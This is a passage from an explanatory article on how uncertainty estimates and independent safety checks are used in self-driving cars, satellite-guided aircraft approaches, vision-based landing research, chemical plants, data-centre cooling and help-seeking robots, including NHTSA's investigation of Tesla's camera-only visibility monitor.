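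Such rules cover only the dangers that somebody wrote down. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. In 108 drives per method, three monitors that checked only local driving safety, one of them a Simplex design, detected none of these faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its task had a detection rate of 59% and raised the share of successful drives from 44% to 73%. The faults were in the commands, so the test does not show how well the rules work when perception gets a distance wrong. But similar faults could go undetected on real roads, where a car that drives into an empty construction closure may not break any distance rule.

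Plausibility checks flag physically impossible outputs. If a detector places a pedestrian at 20 metres and a tenth of a second later at 26, she would have to be moving at 60 m/s. A van that disappears from an open road is also suspicious. These checks can catch errors when a detector changes its answer, but they can't reveal an object it never found.

A simple check can also be wrong when the network is right. An adult 1.7 metres tall might appear 40 pixels tall in an image at a distance of 42 metres. The woman between the vans is visible only from the chest up, and that part of her, about half a metre, appears 40 pixels tall at 12.5 metres. If the network has learned to recognise partly hidden people, it may correctly estimate her distance as 12.5 metres. A check based on the height of a whole adult would reject that estimate and place her about 30 metres too far away.

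Sensor health checks, such as the late-data warning in Autoware's tracker, test for missing data, late data or a blocked lens. Another check detects when the car leaves its operational design domain. Neither needs an uncertainty estimate, but both can miss a brief loss of visibility. For example, when a car is on a permitted road in permitted weather, a camera facing a low sun may deliver every frame on time even though glare has whited out the road in the image.

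### When two sensors disagree

A second type of sensor can reveal what the camera has missed, but the car then needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose the camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. The radar misses one in 100 and raises a false alarm once in 5 hours. If their errors are independent, the choice looks like this:

| When the car brakes | Missed obstacles | False alarms per 100 hours |
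|---|---|---|
| The camera detects something | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Either sensor detects something | 1 in 100,000 | About 21 |
| Both sensors detect something | 11 in 1,000 | Almost none |

If the car brakes only when both the camera and the radar detect an obstacle, it misses 11 times as many obstacles as it would with the camera alone. Braking when either sensor detects one makes misses very rare, but the car then also brakes for all the radar's false alarms.

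Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made a similar objection when the company stopped using radar. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR [signal-to-noise ratio]," he wrote, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. A poor second sensor can make the combined system worse if the software gives it too much weight. But without that sensor, the car also loses a way to detect the camera's errors.

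Other developers of automated vehicles add radar or lidar to their cameras, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, but that does not show which rule their cars follow when the sensors disagree. BMW's engineers have been more specific than most, but their two-out-of-three vote between camera, radar and lidar is an illustration rather than a full account of what their production car does.

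Different sensors can also fail together. Thick fog scatters both visible light and laser pulses, so a lidar may fail to detect an obstacle at about the same time as the camera. The guarantee of the safety layer in Perception Simplex would then no longer hold, because the formula for when detection is certain assumes the lidar works normally.

### Tesla's camera monitor

Tesla began switching its cars to cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver, but this check has no second sensor to draw on. The software is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision.

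NHTSA opened the investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* in 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By the time it closed this first stage in March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine incidents, still with one death. In the crashes it had reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes with missing or late alerts in Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

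The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused crashes to be under-reported.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting a report on it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated version.

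In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links this request to the decision to remove radar.

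Public documents do not show whether the monitor uses predictive uncertainty. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert", and for the training data and thresholds of two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. This suggests that at least part of the monitor is a trained classifier with a cut-off. But a classifier's confidence that the picture is foggy is different from the driving network's estimate of how wrong its own output may be. NHTSA also asks how the system identifies poor visibility, and offers "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as possible answers, so the agency may not have had a full description either.

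Tesla's answers may not settle the question publicly. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight requests, including those on alert thresholds and false braking. Answers about the monitor's detection logic and training data were still due on 12 August. Earlier in the investigation, Tesla asked for marked material to stay confidential "in perpetuity", and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one response has no public version. In a separate case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge found that Tesla's software version data and crash narratives qualify as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

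If NHTSA's concerns are right, the monitor failed in the conditions it was built for. Without a radar to compare against, it presumably has to detect camera problems largely from the cameras' own images. Even as a separate check, it may not be independent of the driving software, because the same flaw in the images could cause both to fail.

### When a check still needs an estimate

An independent check can replace an uncertainty estimate when a simple instrument can measure the danger directly and the car has a safe response. For example, if a lidar detects a parked lorry in the lane and the car is moving slowly enough to stop in time, it can brake regardless of how confident its camera network was about the lorry.

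The distance rule must also allow for the lidar's measurement error. In the earlier example, the simple controller had to take control 17.7 metres from the lorry. If the distance comes from a lidar with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a margin of 1.96 standard deviations raises that to 17.9 metres. If it comes from a camera network with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the figure is 21.7 metres. Engineers can measure the lidar's error in advance and use a fixed margin, at least for clear weather. The network's error may change from one frame to the next, so a rule that uses the network's distances needs either a good estimate of that error or a margin large enough for the worst case.

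Uncertainty estimates are also useful when sensors disagree. If the radar reports an object and the camera does not, the right response depends on how well the camera could see that spot. Some dangers also can't be detected with a simple instrument. A laser can measure the distance to a woman standing between two vans, but not whether she is about to step out or whether the traffic light ahead is red. For those, the car depends on learned predictions or on a cautious rule that assumes the worst.

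The two approaches can also work in sequence, with uncertainty triggering a mild response early and the independent check applying the brakes at the last moment if needed. Suppose the car approaches the woman at 14 m/s and she steps into its lane 15 metres ahead, then stops. Even if a laser-based checker detects her at once and brakes after 0.1 seconds, the car hits her at about 21 km/h. If the detector's uncertain score of 0.55 had already made the car slow to 12 m/s, the same checker would stop it in 13.2 metres.

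## Aircraft, industrial plants and robots that act on uncertainty

Some machines change their behaviour when an uncertainty estimate gets too high. The best-established example is the satellite receiver that guides an aircraft through cloud towards a runway. It constantly computes how wrong its position might be, and if the possible error is too large, the pilot is not allowed to use it for the approach. Comparing such machines with cars helps test the explanations for why cars seldom do the same.

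### Protection levels in satellite navigation

A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. Those distances contain errors, for example when a satellite's clock has drifted or the upper atmosphere has delayed the signal. GPS alone does not reliably warn pilots of large errors, so aviation authorities built augmentation systems to supplement it. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* explains how they work. The American system, WAAS, has 38 ground stations at precisely surveyed positions, so it can measure the errors in the signals. It broadcasts corrections, along with a bound on how wrong each correction may be.

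For each satellite $i$, the receiver adds up four variances. They cover the satellite's clock and orbit, the upper atmosphere, the lower atmosphere, and the receiver itself:

$$\sigma_i^2=\sigma_{\text{clock, orbit}}^2+\sigma_{\text{upper}}^2+\sigma_{\text{lower}}^2+\sigma_{\text{receiver}}^2$$

It combines these with the satellites' positions in the sky to get a standard deviation $\sigma_v$ for the aircraft's height. The vertical protection level is

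$$\text{VPL}=5.33\,\sigma_v$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the height is wrong by more than this is about one in 10 million. Real errors are only roughly normal, so the system uses deliberately inflated variances.

The receiver then compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that the procedure can tolerate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets these limits. The service document for EGNOS, the European augmentation system, lists them:

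| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight over an ocean | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 s |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 s |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 s |

For the last two, ICAO allows a risk of 2 in 10 million per approach that the position is dangerously wrong without a timely warning. The protection levels account for half of that risk. The time to alert is the longest that a pilot may go without a warning once the error exceeds the bound. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, EGNOS divides its six-second time to alert into 5.2 seconds for the system and 0.8 seconds for the cockpit display.

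In an analysis of the Australian and New Zealand system in Coordinates, a navigation magazine, the horizontal protection level was at most 13.11 metres and the vertical one at most 20.55 metres 95% of the time. Both are well below their limits of 40 and 35 metres, so the approach would be available.

The levels peaked when the receiver was using fewer satellites. Suppose the measured distance to each satellite has a standard deviation of 1.23 metres, the average in that analysis, and the satellites are positioned so that the standard deviation of the height is three times as large, 3.69 metres. The vertical protection level is then 19.7 metres. If a few satellites drop out and the height's standard deviation rises to six times that of the distances, the protection level becomes 39.3 metres and the approach is no longer available, even though none of the remaining measurements is less accurate.

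With a bound of 39.3 metres, the pilot could still fly an approach with a higher minimum, the height at which the pilot has to see the runway or break off the landing. According to the manual of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the 35-metre limit applies to approaches that let the pilot descend below 250 feet on instruments. For a minimum of 250 feet or more, the limit is 50 metres. The receiver shows the most accurate level of service that it can support.

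### Why anyone believes the bound

Nobody can check such a bound by waiting for it to fail, because a risk of one in 10 million per 150-second approach amounts to one event in 47.5 years, according to GPS World. Carmakers face the same problem with rare failures, but aviation engineers, unlike carmakers, can get around it because they have listed what can go wrong with the signals. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* names eight sources of error and describes each one's normal size and possible faults, in one satellite or in several at once.

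Long records support the list. The chapter describes five clock and orbit faults in GPS between 2008 and the time it was written. One was a sudden clock error of 20 metres, two were clocks that drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour, and two were wrong orbits, the worse of which caused errors of more than 400 metres. WAAS corrected the smaller errors and warned users about the larger ones when these satellites were in its view. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, is number 95 in its series.

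The system also allows for what it may have failed to observe. When its measurements of the upper atmosphere stop fitting the normal model, it raises the bounds so much that the most demanding approaches become unavailable, though horizontal guidance continues. It keeps the bounds high for a while after the disturbance seems to have ended. Near the edges of coverage, where stations are sparse, it adds a further term in case a disturbance lies between them. In neural-network terms, this is an allowance for epistemic uncertainty. Disturbances of this kind reduce the availability of vertical guidance in North America by less than 0.5%.

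Engineers sometimes have reason to install a monitor that earns no safety credit. Since 2017, one WAAS monitor has checked whether errors in several satellites add up to a larger position error than the bounds allow. It received no credit in the safety calculation when the chapter was written, but its designers hoped to use it later to justify smaller bounds.

### Cameras that look for the runway

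Airbus and several research groups are trying to apply this method to neural networks, so that a camera could guide an aircraft when satellite signals are jammed or missing. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image and gives each location a standard deviation, typically about one pixel. Because the corners' true positions are known, software can search for the aircraft position and orientation that would make them appear where the network located them.

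The standard deviations were well calibrated on ordinary images, though slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues advise against trusting them alone, because a network can give a small standard deviation for a badly wrong estimate on an unfamiliar image. They added a consistency check borrowed from satellite receivers. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom to check whether the corners fit together. The software finds the best-fitting position and orientation, computes where the corners should then appear, and divides the remaining differences by the network's standard deviations. If the results are too large, it rejects the image.

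In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could produce such a picture, so the check detected the error. When the researchers added the same error to all their test images, the check's results were clearly separate from those for normal predictions.

In this design, the uncertainty estimate only sets the scale for judging a discrepancy. Five pixels is alarming if the standard deviation is one pixel but unremarkable if it is five. The software finds the discrepancy by using the runway's known shape, and a car has nothing equivalent for a pedestrian. The check can also miss errors that are perfectly correlated across all four corners, because some aircraft position may fit them exactly. The software then accepts a wrong answer.

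A consistency check gives a yes or no, whereas an approach procedure needs a bound in metres. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived one:

$$\text{PL}=g\,\lambda+k\,\sigma$$

The term $k\sigma$ covers ordinary noise, as in satellite navigation, and $g\lambda$ covers a fault that the check has missed. $\lambda$ is the size of the inconsistency caused by a fault that the check misses at the allowed rate, and $g$ is the position error per unit of inconsistency for the worst such fault.

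They calculated the bounds for a simulated runway, with one pixel of noise. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the bound was more than 700 metres along the runway, and 24 to 52 metres sideways and vertically. If other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, these fell to less than 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. At 1 kilometre, using 30 points instead of four also cut the bound along the runway from over 400 metres to under 26.

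With known orientation, the sideways and vertical figures would fit within the limits for a Category I approach, but Bruvik and colleagues allowed a risk of one in 100,000, which is 50 times ICAO's figure. They also had to assume how often the network badly misplaces a corner, because such faults haven't been recorded as satellite faults have. They chose one in 10,000 per corner and treated the faults as independent.

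The method's safety depends heavily on that assumption because, with only four corners, it can handle a fault in only one corner at a time. If faults are independent, two or more corners fail together in about 6 of every 100 million images, a negligible rate. But if something like a wet, shiny runway makes two corners fail together once in 10,000 images, that alone is ten times the total allowed risk.

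*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Airbus researchers, added uncertainty outputs to a runway detector without changing its original predictions, since changing them might mean certifying the detector again. The uncertainty is needed because the camera's position feeds into a Kalman filter, which requires a variance. On data like the training set, the pixel uncertainties were well calibrated, but the resulting uncertainties in the aircraft's position were less so. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, the detector failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently rise. A filter that used those variances would have given too much weight to bad positions.

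A conformal guarantee would not solve this by itself, because its coverage rate depends on new images resembling the calibration images. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarge the box around a detected runway so that it covers the runway at a chosen rate. They present this as a step towards certification.

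Another option is to monitor the operating conditions as well as the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three monitors in sequence. The first uses position and orientation sensors to check that the aircraft is on a normal approach path. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edge detail is extreme compared with the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network. Their assessment includes false alarms, counting safe images that a monitor wrongly rejects as an "availability cost".

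Their training data also show that this field is far from having a complete list of faults. Only 64% of the images in a public set of 12,212 runway images met their specification for approach paths. The set had no weather data, so they could not check the weather conditions.

### Why plants keep the shutdown separate

In a chemical plant, a controller might hold a reactor at the right temperature. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, cuts off the feed if the temperature passes a fixed limit. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the general standard for safety electronics, requires engineers to consider how independent the two systems are, and engineers usually keep them separate.

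Suppose a reactor's controller loses control once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, an accident happens once in 10,000 years. If 5% of the controller's failures also disable the shutdown system, say because both rely on the same faulty thermometer, an accident happens about once in 200 years.

A learned controller's uncertainty estimate falls on the control side of this divide, not the safety side. It may help in running the plant, because a controller that hands over early will trigger fewer shutdowns. But the shutdown has to protect against the controller's mistakes, including those it makes when its estimated uncertainty is low. IEC 61511 lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective function in the ordinary control system. They would struggle to justify even that for an estimate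 produced by the failing controller itself, when a thermometer and a valve with known failure rates can do the job.

Official advice is similar. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for the AI to fail, and they warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

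### The data centre that discarded doubtful actions

Google DeepMind's controller for cooling data centres, which the company described in 2018, is the clearest industrial case of a network's uncertainty changing what a machine does. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings of the cooling equipment would affect energy use. The system estimated its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the best remaining action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked it again. Operators could switch from AI control back to the plant's conventional rules at any time.

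DeepMind reported that the controller saved about 12% of the cooling energy at first and around 30% after some months. Its account does not include the number of actions the confidence filter removed or any case in which the filter prevented a problem, so the savings are not evidence that the filter worked.

Discarding an action because of the filter sacrificed little, though, because among billions of candidates there is nearly always another almost as good. A car's planner also has many candidate paths, but if the detector has missed a pedestrian, the planner evaluates every path as if the pedestrian were not there.

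In 2022 DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane reported live tests of the approach at two facilities outside Google, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. That controller also considered disagreement within an ensemble of networks when choosing actions. There is little public information on how much Google's own data centres rely on the original system today.

### Robots that ask for help

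KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in 2023, uses uncertainty to decide when a robot should ask a person a question. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model drafts several possible next steps and labels them like the answers in a multiple-choice test, with an extra answer for "none of these". The software then reads the probability the model assigns to each label.

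Conformal prediction uses example tasks to set a score threshold that the correct answer passes in, say, 85% of cases. If the threshold is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both pass, and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, only that answer passes, and the robot goes ahead. For tasks with several steps, the threshold is calibrated on whole sequences, so the guarantee covers the entire task.

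In experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates and needed 10% to 24% less help than the comparison methods. Its guarantee covers the success rate but not how often the robot asks for help. Even using a language model with no knowledge of kitchens, the robot could meet its 85% target by asking at nearly every step.

The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene is correct and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. If the robot misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, KnowNo may choose the wrong step without asking for help. KnowNo handles uncertainty about what a person wants, which is easier to resolve than a car's uncertainty about what is ahead of it at dusk, because the person is there to answer.

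Failure detectors monitor a robot as it moves. FAIL-Detect, from 2025, learns only from a robot's successful runs and measures how unusual the current camera images and planned movements are. SAFE, from the same year, reads the internal features of large models that turn images and instructions into movements, and learns from both successes and failures. Both use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that can change during a task. Calibrating on successful runs limits the rate of false alarms, but it cannot guarantee that the alarm will catch a given share of failures.

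Fewer examples come from outside the laboratory. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company whose robots handle parcels, has remote workers, called crew chiefs, who it says help when a robot cannot determine how to pick something up. This is close to KnowNo in commercial use, since a parcel can wait for a person to help, but the company's claim doesn't establish that a calibrated estimate triggers the request.

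Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, spoke to eight practitioners from four industrial projects, including a robot that dismantles laptops and a group of warehouse robots. The practitioners mainly managed uncertainty through modelling, simulation, digital twins (virtual copies of a machine) and uncertainty quantification. Applying these techniques and taking countermeasures took a lot of manual work. Some people in development knew little about the uncertainties that arise in operation, and some in operation knew little about those that arise in development. The sample is small, but it suggests that engineers study uncertainty more than their robots react to it.

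### Four conditions compared

The table compares these cases with a car on a city street. An error model here means a tested description of how the estimates go wrong and how often.

| Case | Error model | Cheap fallback | Time to act | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided approach | Yes, with long fault records | Higher minimum, or break off the landing | Alert within 6 s | ICAO |
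| Vision-based landing | No | The same | The same | ICAO, but no settled method for networks |
| Learned controller in a chemical plant | No, unlike the separate shutdown | Shutdown, safe but expensive | Often minutes | The operator, under IEC 61511 and local law |
| Data-centre cooling | Not published | Another action, or conventional control | Minutes | The company |
| KnowNo | Calibration examples | A question | As long as the person needs | The user |
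| Car on a city street | No | Sometimes | Often under 2 s | No agreed figure for a network's errors |

Data-centre cooling and KnowNo suggest that engineers will act on an uncertainty estimate without a proven error model or an official risk limit, provided that there is time for a fallback and it wastes little. In these systems, an unnecessary fallback uses a little extra electricity or takes a few seconds of someone's attention. No assessor has to be convinced that either system's estimate prevents deaths.

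The two kinds of landing guidance come closer to a controlled comparison, because the aircraft, the runway, the option of climbing away and the aviation authority are the same. Satellite receivers have the error model and are in daily use, while camera systems lack it and are still at the research stage. The camera systems are also much newer, which may explain part of the difference, but Bruvik and colleagues say the missing fault rate has to be settled before pilots could use their bounds.

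These cases provide little evidence about computing demands, because none of the systems had to run a large network five times between two camera frames. A protection level takes a small matrix calculation, and the cooling controller had five minutes for each decision.

Satellite bounds are not well calibrated in the usual sense, because they are far too wide. Under normal conditions, WAAS's vertical error is below 1.2 metres 95% of the time, while the Australian and New Zealand bounds reached about 20 metres. That is acceptable for aircraft because the alert limit is 35 metres. A car has less than a metre to spare on each side of its lane, so it could not drive with a bound that wide.
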